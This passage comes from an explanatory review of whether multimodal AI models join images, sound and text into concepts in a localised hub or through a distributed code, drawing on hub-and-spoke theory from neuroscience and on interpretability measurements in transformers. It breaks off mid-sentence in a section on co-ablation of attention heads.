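# Where multimodal AI models bind concepts across modalities: a localised hub or a distributed code

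## How does a multimodal model take in pictures, sound and text, and what is there to bind?

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts more than one kind of input, or modality, usually text and images and sometimes sound and video. A good model that accepts text, images and sound can identify the animal from a photograph of a dog, a recording of a bark or the word "dog", even though these are very different kinds of data. Somewhere between the input and the answer, the model has to connect all three with the same concept.

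Researchers disagree about where in the model this happens. It may happen in a hub, a limited part of the model that information from every modality must pass through to be joined into a concept. This idea comes from the hub-and-spoke theory of the human brain. Alternatively, there may be no hub, and the concept may be encoded across much of the model.

### From raw data to vectors

The core of most multimodal models is a language model, which works on vectors (long lists of numbers). A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a current model that takes text, images, audio and video and has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. A common word like "dog" is normally a single token.

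The photograph first goes through an encoder, a separate neural network that turns raw data of one modality into vectors. Most image encoders cut the picture into small square patches, make a vector from each patch, and then pass information between the vectors over a series of layers. The encoder of the open model LLaVA-1.5, for example, takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes. Its patches are 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 vectors.

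According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), each of these vectors has 1,024 numbers, but the language model takes vectors of 5,120. A connector, which in LLaVA-1.5 is a small two-layer network, converts them to that length. The photograph then occupies 576 positions in the model's input, alongside the words of the user's question.

Qwen3.8-Omni converts the bark into a spectrogram, a grid that records the sound's strength in each of 128 frequency bands, in 10-millisecond steps. An audio encoder compresses the steps sixteenfold, so each vector covers about 160 milliseconds. A one-second bark becomes roughly six vectors, which a separate connector adapts for the language model.

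The encoders' earlier training has usually involved some language. LLaVA's image encoder learned from pictures with captions, and the general audio encoder in Qwen3.8-Omni learned from recordings with transcripts. The image encoder's output may therefore already carry a good deal of information about dogs, even though the encoder receives no text while it processes the photograph.

### Inside the language model

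The language model inside a multimodal model, called its backbone, is a transformer, a network built as a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the embedding or the connector's output. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it, typically first the attention output and then the feed-forward output.

Attention moves information between positions. Each position i computes a query from its own vector, and compares it with a key computed from the vector at each position j. The better the match, the larger the weight α<sub>ij</sub>, and the weights for one position sum to 1. As Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, sets it out, the output at position i is then

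Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub> W<sub>V</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

where W<sub>V</sub> is a learned matrix that determines which information moves. When a user asks "What animal is this?" after a photograph, the positions of the question can draw information from the 576 image positions in this way. In most language models the flow runs in one direction only, from earlier positions to later ones. In a standard transformer attention is also the only route between positions, so whatever the text positions contain about the photograph must have come through it. Some newer backbones have a second route. Qwen3.8-Omni combines attention with layers that keep a running summary of everything that came before.

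The feed-forward layer works on each position separately and consists of thousands of units called neurons. In the simplest version, neuron n takes the dot product of the vector x and a learned vector u<sub>n</sub>, then applies a fixed function f to get its activation a<sub>n</sub> = f(u<sub>n</sub> · x). It then adds a<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub> to the residual stream, where v<sub>n</sub> is another learned vector, so the activation only changes how much of v<sub>n</sub> is added. A neuron that is active for both photographs of dogs and the word "dog" would be one sign that the model's representations of the two overlap.

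A concept here means a kind of thing or a property, such as "dog" or "red", that an input in any modality can be about. A model does not need a separate neuron for each concept. It may represent "dog" as a feature direction, a direction in the space of possible vectors along which inputs about dogs reach further than other inputs do. If x is the vector at a given position and d is the direction, the dot product x · d measures how strongly "dog" is represented there. Many neurons can each contribute a little to the same direction, so a search through single neurons may miss a concept that the model represents.

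After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and uses these probabilities to pick the next token. The three inputs must converge to some extent here, because the answer "dog" is the same token whether a picture, a sound or a word led to it. Researchers want to know how much the model has joined the three inputs before that point, and where.

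### Four designs, four meeting points

Not all multimodal models follow this path. The oldest of the four designs has no shared backbone at all. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder side by side. Each boils its input down to one vector, and a linear projection places both vectors in a joint space. Training used 400 million pictures with their texts, in batches of 32,768. For every batch the model had to pick out the real pairs among about a billion possible ones. If s<sub>ij</sub> is the cosine similarity of picture i and caption j (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way), the loss for picture i is

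−log [ exp(s<sub>ii</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s<sub>ij</sub>/τ) ]

with a learned constant τ, and a matching term for each caption. The loss falls when a picture lies closer to its own caption than to the others. The two modalities meet only in this comparison at the very end, and no layer processes both.

Sound can be added to the same space. In *ImageBind* (2023), Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues kept a trained image encoder and text encoder fixed, and trained an audio encoder to match the soundtracks of videos with their frames. They never trained it on sound paired with text. The model could still sort recordings into 50 classes by comparing them with the class names. It got 66.9% right, compared with about 2% for guessing and 97% for the best specialised system. A bark ends up near the word "dog" because both lie near pictures of dogs. Pictures link sound to text only during training.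 Afterwards, the audio encoder places a bark in the space without using the image encoder.

In the second design, which the worked example follows, an encoder and a connector feed a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the first LLaVA this way in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. They used the image encoder from CLIP and, as the connector, a single matrix W that turns the image vectors Z into H = W · Z. They first trained only W, on 595,000 pictures with captions, and kept the language model and encoder fixed. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about pictures.

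Liu and colleagues describe the first stage as aligning image features with the language model's word embeddings. But the training objective only rewards correct captions, so the vectors for a picture of a dog need not resemble the embedding of "dog" as long as the language model can produce the caption from them. The connector gives image vectors the same length as word vectors, but researchers have to measure whether it also gives them the same meaning.

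In this design the modalities can meet in any layer of the backbone. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a connector that merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token. The model also uses a technique called DeepStack, which takes features from three depths of the image encoder and adds them to the residual stream in the first three layers of the backbone, so the picture enters the backbone several times.

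Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models rely more on the picture entering at the input or at later layers. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, sent the altered version through one entry and the original through the other, and asked the model for the object's colour. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, altering the picture at the input changed 65 to 74% of the answers, and altering it at the later layers changed none. The original DeepStack model showed the reverse, with 5% changed at the input and 63% at the later layers. The later entries can still affect Qwen3-VL's answers, though. In a test with striped shapes, conflicting stripes at those entries switched 20% of the larger model's answers when the main picture was sharp, and 81% when it was slightly blurred. A model's architecture is therefore a poor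 guide to which entries it relies on after training.

Meta chose a third design for its Llama models, which keeps image tokens out of the backbone's layers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding cross-attention layers after every fourth attention layer of a finished language model. In cross-attention, the queries come from the text positions and the keys from the image encoder's output, so text positions can take in information from the picture even though the picture has no positions in the backbone. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that Llama 3.2 Vision works this way. The developers trained the encoder and the new layers but froze the original weights, which guaranteed that performance on pure text would not suffer. Keeping image tokens out of the backbone also saved computation, since its large feed-forward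 layers never had to process them. For anyone looking for a hub, this means that a feed-forward neuron in the backbone can respond to the photographed dog only at a text position, after cross-attention has brought the information there.

Chameleon, also from Meta, goes furthest in treating all input alike. Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) explain in *MoMa* that a learned image tokenizer turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, each chosen from 8,192 codes that share a vocabulary with the text tokens. A single transformer, trained on about 10 trillion tokens, learns to predict the next token, whether text or image, so it can generate pictures as well as text. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) counts Fuyu and EVE among the early examples of a related design that has no image tokenizer and passes image patches straight into the transformer.

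A single transformer does not have to use the same neurons for images and text. Lin and colleagues also built a variant of Chameleon with separate groups of feed-forward neurons for image tokens and text tokens, which shared only the attention layers. To reach a given training loss, it needed 3.7 times less computation than an ordinary model that used a similar amount per token. A version whose groups each accepted both kinds of token needed 3 times less. The advantage of separate groups over mixed ones came entirely from images, and text did slightly worse. Training loss doesn't measure how well a model joins concepts, so the result leaves open whether "dog" was one concept or two in that model. But it shows that a model can learn both modalities efficiently without any feed-forward neurons that process both image and text tokens.

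The second design matters most for the evidence. In their survey of current architectures, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that models with a dedicated image encoder still dominate image understanding.

### Two meanings of "binding"

Binding means joining the pictures, sound and text a model receives about one kind of thing into one concept. The word is used this way both for ImageBind and in the question of whether models have a hub.

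Psychologists and neuroscientists also use "binding" for the different problem of tracking which properties belong to which object in a scene. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) gives the example of telling a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri and Campbell, 2026) reports that vision-language models still make such mistakes in scenes with several objects. A model could have a perfect concept of "dog" across all modalities and still mix up which of two dogs wears the red collar.

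The photograph arrives as hundreds of vectors, the bark as about six and the word as one, and all of them can lead to the answer "dog". Do all three have to come together in some limited part of the model to produce that answer, or does the model produce it using many parts, some for pictures, some for sound and some for text, and the links between them?

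## What does the hub-and-spoke theory say about concepts in the brain?

Neurologists have asked the same question about the human brain for more than a century. As Lambon Ralph (2014) explains in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*, Theodor Meynert and Carl Wernicke assumed that the brain stores the taste of an apple in the areas for taste, its shape in the areas for vision and its name in the areas for language, with direct links between all these stores. Tasting an apple would then bring back its shape, colour and name. On this older view, called the distributed-only account, the concept "apple" is only the joint activity of these stores and has no location of its own.

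Meynert and Wernicke predicted that damage to one area would remove one kind of knowledge, such as the sounds of words, and that only damage to most of the cortex would affect concepts in general.

### Evidence from semantic dementia

Semantic dementia is hard to reconcile with that prediction. The disease shrinks the anterior temporal lobes, the front parts of the lobes behind the temples, and patients gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. Their perception, short-term memory and memory for recent events stay relatively intact. According to Lambon Ralph, the loss appears in tests with words, pictures, sounds, smells and touch, and when patients speak, draw or use objects. By contrast, people with word deafness, whose damage affects a single modality, cannot understand a spoken word but still know what the thing is when they read its name or see a picture of it.

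The loss also affects the same concepts in each modality. *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe* (Murphy, Rueschemeyer and colleagues, 2017) notes that patients perform very consistently when tested on the same concept in several ways. A patient who no longer recognises a thing from its name tends not to recognise it from a picture either.

In *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) collected drawings that 19 patients made after hearing only the name of an animal or object. One patient first drew a duck with a beak and two legs, but from a year later onwards gave it four legs and a squarish body. Naming declined in much the same way in an earlier study that Anand and colleagues cite, in which a patient saw the same pictures four times over a year and a half. The patient called the elephant "elephant",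 then "horse" twice, then "animal", and the chicken "chicken" twice, then "bird", then "animal". Distinctive features disappear first and general ones last, whether patients are naming a picture or drawing from a name.

However, the disease locates the hub only roughly, since Murphy and colleagues point out that the damage increasingly reaches frontal and posterior temporal areas as well. The diagnosis also introduces a bias. *Unifying Divergent Conceptions in Nonfluent/Agrammatic and Semantic Primary Progressive Aphasia* (Teichmann and Nakamura, 2026) explains that the criteria for semantic dementia require both verbal and non-verbal loss, so patients whose loss is mainly verbal may receive another diagnosis.

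Experiments on healthy volunteers avoid both problems. Transcranial magnetic stimulation briefly disturbs a small area of cortex through the skull. Lambon Ralph describes one such study, in which stimulating the anterior temporal lobe slowed people's naming of animals and man-made things equally. Stimulating a parietal area involved in handling objects slowed only the naming of man-made things, mainly those that people manipulate. This fits a system in which one area serves all concepts and others each contribute one kind of knowledge.

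### A network with a hub

Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004), in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, built a small neural network to show how such a system could work. Its visual layer has one unit for each visual property, such as "has limbs" or "is round". Its verbal layer has one unit for each name or statement, such as "goose", "can fly" or "lives in Africa". These two layers are the spokes. They have no direct connections to each other, but each exchanges signals with a third layer, the semantic layer, which is therefore a hub by design.

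Every unit has an activation between 0 and 1. To show the network a picture of a canary, the researchers switch on the visual units for a canary's properties and hold them there. The other units then update their activations again and again:

a<sub>i</sub> ← σ( Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> a<sub>j</sub> )

Here w<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Activity spreads from the visual layer to the hub, on to the verbal layer and back, until the units' activity stops changing. In a trained network, the verbal units for the canary's name and for true statements about it are then on.

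In each round of training, the network receives one kind of information about a thing, such as its appearance, its name or a description. The researchers let activity spread, remove the input, let the network run for several more steps, and then compare the activity of its visual and verbal units with the thing's true properties. A learning algorithm slightly adjusts every connection to reduce the difference. The network thus learns to reproduce all the properties it was trained on for a thing from any one kind of information about it.

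Training gives each thing a pattern of activity over many of the hub's units, without anyone assigning meanings to those units. Similar things get similar patterns over the same units. A hub can therefore occupy a limited part of a system even though its code is distributed over many units.

When the researchers damaged the hub, the network made the same kinds of errors as the patients. It always lost more knowledge of specific things than of general categories. This is because telling a canary from a robin takes a much more exact pattern than telling an animal from a vehicle, not because the network stores specific things separately. A slightly distorted canary pattern is still among the patterns for birds, so the network keeps the properties that birds share but loses those that distinguish a canary from other birds.

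### Why have a hub at all?

In 2007 Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers distinguished two views of how the brain represents concepts, in terms that researchers still use. On both views, a wide network of areas stores what things look, sound and feel like. This network is enough on the distributed-only view, but on the distributed-plus-hub view the brain also needs an area that stores no features itself but represents how similar concepts are. For instance, this hub would represent a flute and a violin as close in meaning even though they look and feel quite different. If there is such a hub, damage to it should impair every task that depends on concepts, whatever the type of concept and whatever the modality of the question or the answer. The distributed-plus-hub view has since inspired a similar "semantic hub" claim about language models.

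Lambon Ralph gives several reasons why direct links would not be enough. People rarely see a bird fly and lay eggs at the same moment, so something has to combine what they learn on different occasions. Appearances can also mislead. For example, a pear is shaped more like a light bulb than like an orange (Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga, 2026, *Controlled Semantic Cognition*).

His most technical reason is that features combine in ways a simple sum cannot capture. Suppose that things belong to a group if they have exactly one of two features. A unit that adds up weighted features and fires when the sum exceeds a threshold t cannot pick out this group. The weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub> would each have to exceed t, so that the unit fires for either feature alone. The threshold could not be negative, or the unit would fire for things with neither feature. But then w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>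 also exceeds t, so the unit fires for things with both features. A network with an intermediate layer can solve the problem, because that layer can represent combinations of features.

This argument shows that concepts need an intermediate layer, but not that all modalities need to share one. A brain could have one area that joins sight and sound, another that joins sight and touch, and so on.

### Comparing seven architectures

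Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph tested this possibility in simulations published in 2021, which Jackson and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper. They built seven networks with different wiring but the same number of units and connections. Each had input and output areas for three artificial senses. Some had only areas for single senses, some had one hub for all three, and some had areas that each joined two senses, with or without the full hub. The networks also differed in whether they had one or two layers of processing units, and in whether they had a few shortcut connections that skipped a layer between the senses and the hub.

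The networks received a concept's features in one sense, together with a signal indicating which sense to answer in. Three possible inputs and three possible outputs made nine tasks. The researchers trained every network until it could do all nine, so accuracy could not distinguish the architectures. Instead, they measured how similar the patterns of activity inside each network were for each pair of concepts, and checked whether these similarities matched the concepts' similarity across all three senses. In the best case, the pattern for a pear would resemble the pattern for an orange even when the network was processing only shape. They also measured how fast the networks learned.

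The best network had a single hub, two layers and shortcuts. Networks with only direct links between the senses did not form concepts that reflected all three senses, and neither did networks with areas for pairs of senses. Adding such areas to a network that already had a hub made it worse. Jackson and colleagues explain that the network can then translate sight into sound without using the hub, so the hub takes part in fewer of the nine tasks and has less chance to learn what all the senses have in common.

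Depth helped because the first layer could pick up regularities within one sense and the second could relate the senses to each other. But deep networks learn slowly, since training has to adjust several sets of connections in a row. Shortcuts sped up learning by providing a shorter path. They also improved the quality of the concepts, although each step of the normal route had about nine times as many connections. Jackson and colleagues are less sure why quality improved, but they suggest that rough information reaches the hub early and that the hub can then guide the processing of details.

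The signal specifying which sense to answer in worked best when it entered the network away from the hub. The hub could then represent a concept the same way in every task, while other parts of the network selected the features each task required.

These results are good evidence that a hub helps a small network find structure across senses, but weaker evidence about what any large system must do. The researchers judged the networks by how well they captured structure across all the senses, a task that suits a hub. They also kept all the networks equally small, and a much larger network may have room for separate areas for each pair of senses. Most importantly for any search for a hub, all seven architectures learned to give the right answers, so correctly naming a dog from a photograph and from a bark does not show whether a system has a hub.

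### The graded hub

Early versions of the theory described the hub as amodal, or belonging to no modality. Most hub theorists now describe a graded hub, in which areas close to the visual pathway respond more to vision, areas close to the auditory pathway respond more to sound, and the area between them responds most evenly to all modalities.

Murphy and colleagues found differences of this kind by scanning 19 people as they read and heard words for sounds, such as "loud", and words for looks, such as "shiny". They trained a classifier to use brain activity during spoken words to tell the two kinds of meaning apart, then tested it on written words, and also did the reverse. This worked in the lower part of the anterior temporal lobe, so spoken and written words of the same kind had some activity in common there. Activity in the upper part instead carried information about whether a word was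 spoken or written. The experiment tests directly for a shared code, but it is limited because it included no pictures and compared two broad groups of words instead of single concepts.

The simulations suggest how a graded hub could arise. In the best-performing network, only the deepest layer, the hub, received input from all three senses. But it also sent signals back to earlier layers, so they came to reflect several senses too, more strongly the closer they were to the hub. An area that responds to both pictures and sounds may therefore not be where the two are first combined.

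Tiesinga and colleagues looked for such a meeting point in people with epilepsy who had electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. They recorded signals while the patients watched short clips of a man or a woman moving an object. When the patients had to judge the person's sex, signals travelled from the underside of the anterior temporal lobe to its tip and then, more strongly, back. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the senses probably meet at the tip. Lambon Ralph had placed the centre of the hub on the underside, where brain scans usually show the most activity, about two centimetres behind the tip at one commonly used location. Jackson and colleagues reply that the responses at the tip lasted less than 150 milliseconds, too short for scanners to pick up reliably.

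The recordings support a route into the tip and back, but they do not yet show that the tip combines information from different senses, because all the clips were visual. The analysis also covered only the right side of the brain. The match with the simulations is not an independent assessment, since Jackson led the simulations and Tiesinga led the recordings.

The recordings are also consistent with a code that uses many neurons for each concept. Jackson and colleagues report that each kind of person activated about two thirds of the neurons at the tip. This is not a count of single cells, because the electrodes pick up the combined activity of about a cubic millimetre of tissue.

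In *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Models of the Anterior Temporal Lobe*, Gonzalez Alam, Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hub is graded or a patchwork of specialised areas with sharp borders. They used scans of 164 people to trace the connections of five neighbouring areas, which form an arc from the top of the anterior temporal lobe around its underside to its inner surface. If the hub is graded, the middle of the arc should connect most strongly to parts of the brain that combine modalities, and the ends should connect more to areas for single senses. The data largely fit this prediction, and scans of another 191 people at rest gave a similar result. However, the innermost area had more connections to combining regions than the researchers expected. The predicted shift from auditory to visual connections was also only partial, and it did not clearly appear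 in the second group. The researchers conclude that the hub is largely graded but contains some specialised patches. Their study maps connections, so it provides little evidence about which concepts each area represents.

### Accounts without a single hub

Supporters of embodied cognition, the modern successor to the distributed-only account, point out that understanding a word activates brain areas for the senses and movements it relates to. "Kick" activates areas for movement, and "cinnamon" activates areas for smell. The hub-and-spoke theory also predicts this, because the features of a concept remain in the spokes. *Concepts, Control, and Context* (2018) describes a common middle position, in which this activity is necessary for a concept but not sufficient. Since both accounts predict activity in the spokes, semantic dementia is so important to the debate because the effects of damage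 to the proposed hub can distinguish between them.

Antonio Damasio proposed convergence zones, brain areas that bring together fragments of knowledge stored near the sensory areas but don't store the concept themselves. Bonnì, Borghi and colleagues (2023), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Effects on the Neural Substrate of Conceptual Representations*, observe that all current theories draw on this idea but disagree about whether there is one such zone or several. The main evidence for several zones comes from patients who lose knowledge of one category of things. Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues described four people with damage to the anterior temporal lobes who had lost knowledge of animals and plants, and two with damage to the left frontal and parietal lobes who had trouble mainly with tools and other man-made things.

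Lambon Ralph replies that patients with semantic dementia rarely show such differences once researchers match the test items for factors such as familiarity. In *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* (Snowden, Harris and colleagues, 2019), patients named an average of 6.9 out of 20 living things and 9.7 out of 20 man-made things, but the man-made things were also more familiar, which may explain the gap. Damage to the spokes could explain the trouble with tools, as in the stimulation experiment on naming.

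The angular gyrus, further back in the parietal lobe, is another candidate for an integrating region. It is well connected to many other areas and responds more to words than to meaningless strings of letters. Jackson and colleagues argue that damage outside the anterior temporal lobes does not destroy concepts, so regions like this must have another role, such as selecting the knowledge a task requires. Lambon Ralph is more cautious. He notes that the angular gyrus takes part in many unrelated tasks, and thinks that nearby areas may divide the storing and selecting of knowledge between them.

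Abstract concepts such as "justice" raise a different doubt, since they offer little to see or hear that a hub could combine. The usual answer is that language is also a source of experience, so the hub can draw on words as well as pictures. But damage does not affect all concepts equally. Liuzzi, Meersmans and colleagues (2025), in *Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia*, studied ten people with a diagnosis that largely overlaps with semantic dementia. Such patients often have more trouble with concrete words than with abstract ones, whereas most other brain damage has the opposite effect.

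Liuzzi and colleagues showed people sets of three words and asked which two were closest in meaning. Healthy people's judgements depended partly on how concrete and how pleasant the words were. The patients' judgements still depended on pleasantness but no longer on concreteness, possibly because they had lost visual knowledge, which concrete words depend on more. The study is small and included only patients at an early stage of the disease, but its results count against the simplest version of the theory, in which damage to the hub weakens every kind of meaning equally.

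The most persistent challenge to the theory comes from Julie Snowden and Guido Gainotti, who have argued that the left anterior temporal lobe stores verbal knowledge and the right stores pictorial knowledge. Patients with damage mainly on the left tend to have trouble with words first, and those with damage mainly on the right tend to have trouble recognising faces. Bonnì and colleagues reported a similar division after applying weak electric currents to healthy people's heads. Stimulation on the left affected choices about words and stimulation on the right affected choices about pictures, but only ten people took part in that half of the experiment.

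Lambon Ralph accepts the differences and explains them by wiring. The left side has stronger links to speech, so damage there affects naming more. The same amount of damage also impairs understanding of words more than pictures, because a word's form gives no clue to its meaning, while an object's shape often does. He adds that damage to one side usually causes much milder problems than damage to both. If the two sides can compensate for each other, this is a case of degeneracy, and a study of damage to one side could miss a hub that spans both.

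Snowden and colleagues also question the hub's location. They report that in 32 patients with semantic dementia, poor understanding of words was linked more to damage in the posterior temporal lobe than in the anterior. However, in their region-by-region ratings, the strongest correlation (−0.62) was with the front of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the anterior temporal lobe, near where Lambon Ralph places the hub's centre. The correlation at the tip was −0.46 and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The ratings therefore count more against a hub centred on the tip, as Jackson and colleagues now propose, than against one centred on the underside.

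Snowden and colleagues also object that hub theorists have repeatedly revised the idea to fit results like these, from an amodal store to a graded hub that differs between left and right. These revisions make the theory harder to tell apart from its rival, but the two still make different predictions about damage confined to the left side. If the left side stores only verbal knowledge, as the rival theory holds, such damage should leave non-verbal knowledge intact. If both sides form one hub, sensitive tests should find some loss of non-verbal knowledge too. Semantic dementia can rarely settle this because, as Teichmann and Nakamura point out, the damage is confined to one side only in the earliest stages.

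## What would a hub or a distributed code look like inside a transformer?

Hub theorists can point to a piece of tissue that disease shrinks and a magnetic pulse disturbs. A transformer has no obvious counterpart, so researchers first have to decide what they would accept as a hub. The choice between a hub and a distributed code also combines three questions that have separate answers:

- Do the modalities share a code, so that a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" produce the same pattern of activity?
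- Does that pattern lie in one place, or does it extend over much of the model?
- Does the pattern involve few units or many?

In the hub network that Rogers and colleagues built, pictures and names share a code that lies in a single layer but uses many units. A model could instead represent "dog" with a few neurons scattered over thirty layers, which would be a sparse code without a hub. Images and text could also use different neurons in the same layer, so the two codes would be in one place but not shared.

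The claim that language models have a "semantic hub" is mainly an answer to the question about sharing. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, write M(x) for the vector that a model computes from an input x. Their basic test is whether related inputs of different kinds are more similar than unrelated ones, for example whether

sim( M(photograph of a dog), M("dog") ) > sim( M(photograph of a dog), M("car") )

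One alternative is a model that divides its space into separate subspaces, one for each kind of data. The test can distinguish these two possibilities, but a model can pass it using five neurons or five thousand, in one layer or in all of them.

### What counts as a place?

In a transformer, a "place" can be a band of layers, a set of token positions, a set of components such as neurons or attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer), or a subspace (a limited set of directions in the residual stream). A code can be localised in one of these senses and distributed in another.

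Claims about a hub often concern layers. For example, *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) concludes that images and text mix mainly in the intermediate layers.

A token position that began as a word can later hold information about a picture. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a patching experiment on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers replaced activations at the image positions, the text positions or both with those from another run, and scored how much more a matching run helped than a mismatched one. In the first layer, only replacing the image positions helped, with a score of 0.96. By layer 24, the image positions scored 0.37 and the text positions 0.36, while replacing both together scored 0.88. Attention had probably carried part of the visual information to the text positions by then, so neither group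 held all of it.

A hub could be a subspace of the residual stream that many layers use, without any layer or neuron dedicated to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a single attention head works with a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of thousands, so different layers can exchange different information through the same stream without interfering.

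Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). For each word in the vocabulary, they computed the direction along which a small push most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. Between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, these directions carry concepts that the model can report and reason with. Typically about 25 are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

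That small share strongly affects what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then swapped that item for another inside the model. When they swapped only the part of the item's vector that lay along these directions, about 6 to 7% of its variance, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. The figure was 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector, scaled to the same size.

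The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, stress that this structure has no dedicated neurons, since its directions run through ordinary neurons that also carry other information. It isn't strictly a subspace either, because the directions together span most of the residual stream. It is small only in its share of the model's activity, and it extends over more than half of the layers. Most of the experiments used text, so they don't show that the structure joins modalities.

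### Four toy networks

A toy example helps show what researchers can learn from common measurements. In it, 100 units may help to represent "dog", and a later part of the model adds up their activity. A total of 100 is enough to produce the answer "dog", and a higher total makes no difference.

In network A, the same five units each have an activity of 20 for both the photograph and the word. In network B, all 100 units have an activity of 1 for both. In network C, 50 units have an activity of 2 for the photograph, and the other 50 have an activity of 2 for the word. Network D has two copies of A's group of five, and both respond to the photograph and the word. Its total activity is 200, so either copy is enough on its own.

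All four networks give the right answer for both inputs. The table shows how similar their activity is for the photograph and the word, and how much of the required signal remains after two kinds of lesion. For each lesion, the researcher uses photographs to choose what to remove.

| Network | Image–text cosine similarity | Signal left without the five strongest units | Signal left without the "dog" direction |
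|---|---|---|---|
| A: five shared units | 1 | None | None |
| B: 100 shared units | 1 | 95% for both | None |
| C: 50 units for images, 50 for text | 0 | 90% for images, 100% for text | None for images, 100% for text |
| D: two copies of five shared units | 1 | 100% for both | None |

Cosine similarity is 1 in A and B because the photograph and the word produce identical patterns. It is 0 in C because no unit is active for both.

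Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activity that lies along it. If h is the vector of activities and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the operation is

h ← h − (h · v)v

In network B, v has the value 0.1 for every unit, so h · v is 10 and removing the direction subtracts 1 from each unit. In network A, it subtracts 20 from each of the five active units. Nothing remains in either case, so neither cosine similarity nor direction removal can distinguish a code that uses five units from one that uses 100.

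Both measurements depend only on lengths and angles, which rotating the axes does not change. Apart from its overall size, A's pattern is a rotation of B's, so only an operation tied to the axes, such as switching off individual units, can distinguish them. The choice of units also matters, because removing five at random leaves 95% of the signal on average in both networks, and in A it misses all five important units 77% of the time.

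In theory, the number of residual stream coordinates that carry "dog" has no special meaning, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates are special in practice, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the updates for each coordinate separately. Counting active neurons makes sense in a feed-forward layer, where the model applies a fixed non-linear function to each neuron, so rotating their axes would change what it computes.

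Even so, a concept that uses few neurons may share them with other concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes two extremes: a local code, with a separate neuron for everything the network represents, and a maximally dense code, in which every neuron is needed to represent every input. Network A is near the local extreme. If each concept had its own five units, 100 units would be enough for 20 concepts. But there are about 75 million ways to choose five units out of 100, so a network can represent many more concepts if they share units. Switching off the units for "dog" would then damage other concepts too.

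Measurements can also make separate codes look shared, as network C illustrates. Suppose that every input adds a constant activity of 10 to all 100 units. The photograph then produces 12 in its own 50 units and 10 in the others, and the word does the reverse. Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.98, but the photograph is now also about as similar to the word "car". Wu and colleagues compare related with unrelated inputs because absolute similarities are hard to interpret. If the constant activity differs between modalities, it can instead make a shared code look separate.

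Direction removal can mislead in a similar way if the researcher finds the "dog" direction by averaging the activity for the photograph and the word. In network C, removing this direction leaves the photograph with +1 in each image unit and −1 in each text unit. These values cancel when the later part of the model adds them up, and the same happens for the word. Both modalities therefore fail together, as they would with a shared code, even though the photograph and the word have no active units in common. A later part that took input only from the image units would still receive half of the photograph's signal. The effect of removing a direction depends on how the rest of the model uses the activity, as well as on the code.

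### Why one lesion is not enough

Removing one component at a time gives misleading results in Network D. Switching off either group of five changes nothing, so each group looks irrelevant, but switching off both destroys the concept. Duplication is compatible with a very sparse code, since a network with dedicated neurons can have several copies of each (*Optimal localist and distributed coding of spatiotemporal spike patterns*, 2018).

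Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, study a real case that resembles D. GPT-2 small, an early text-only language model, can complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads help produce the answer "Mary". The model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing these backups as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from the heads' separate effects.

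Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup that is completely inactive until the main part fails can look exactly like an irrelevant unit, as long as researchers examine units one by one in the intact model. Their solution is to measure how much a component's importance grows after the main part is gone:

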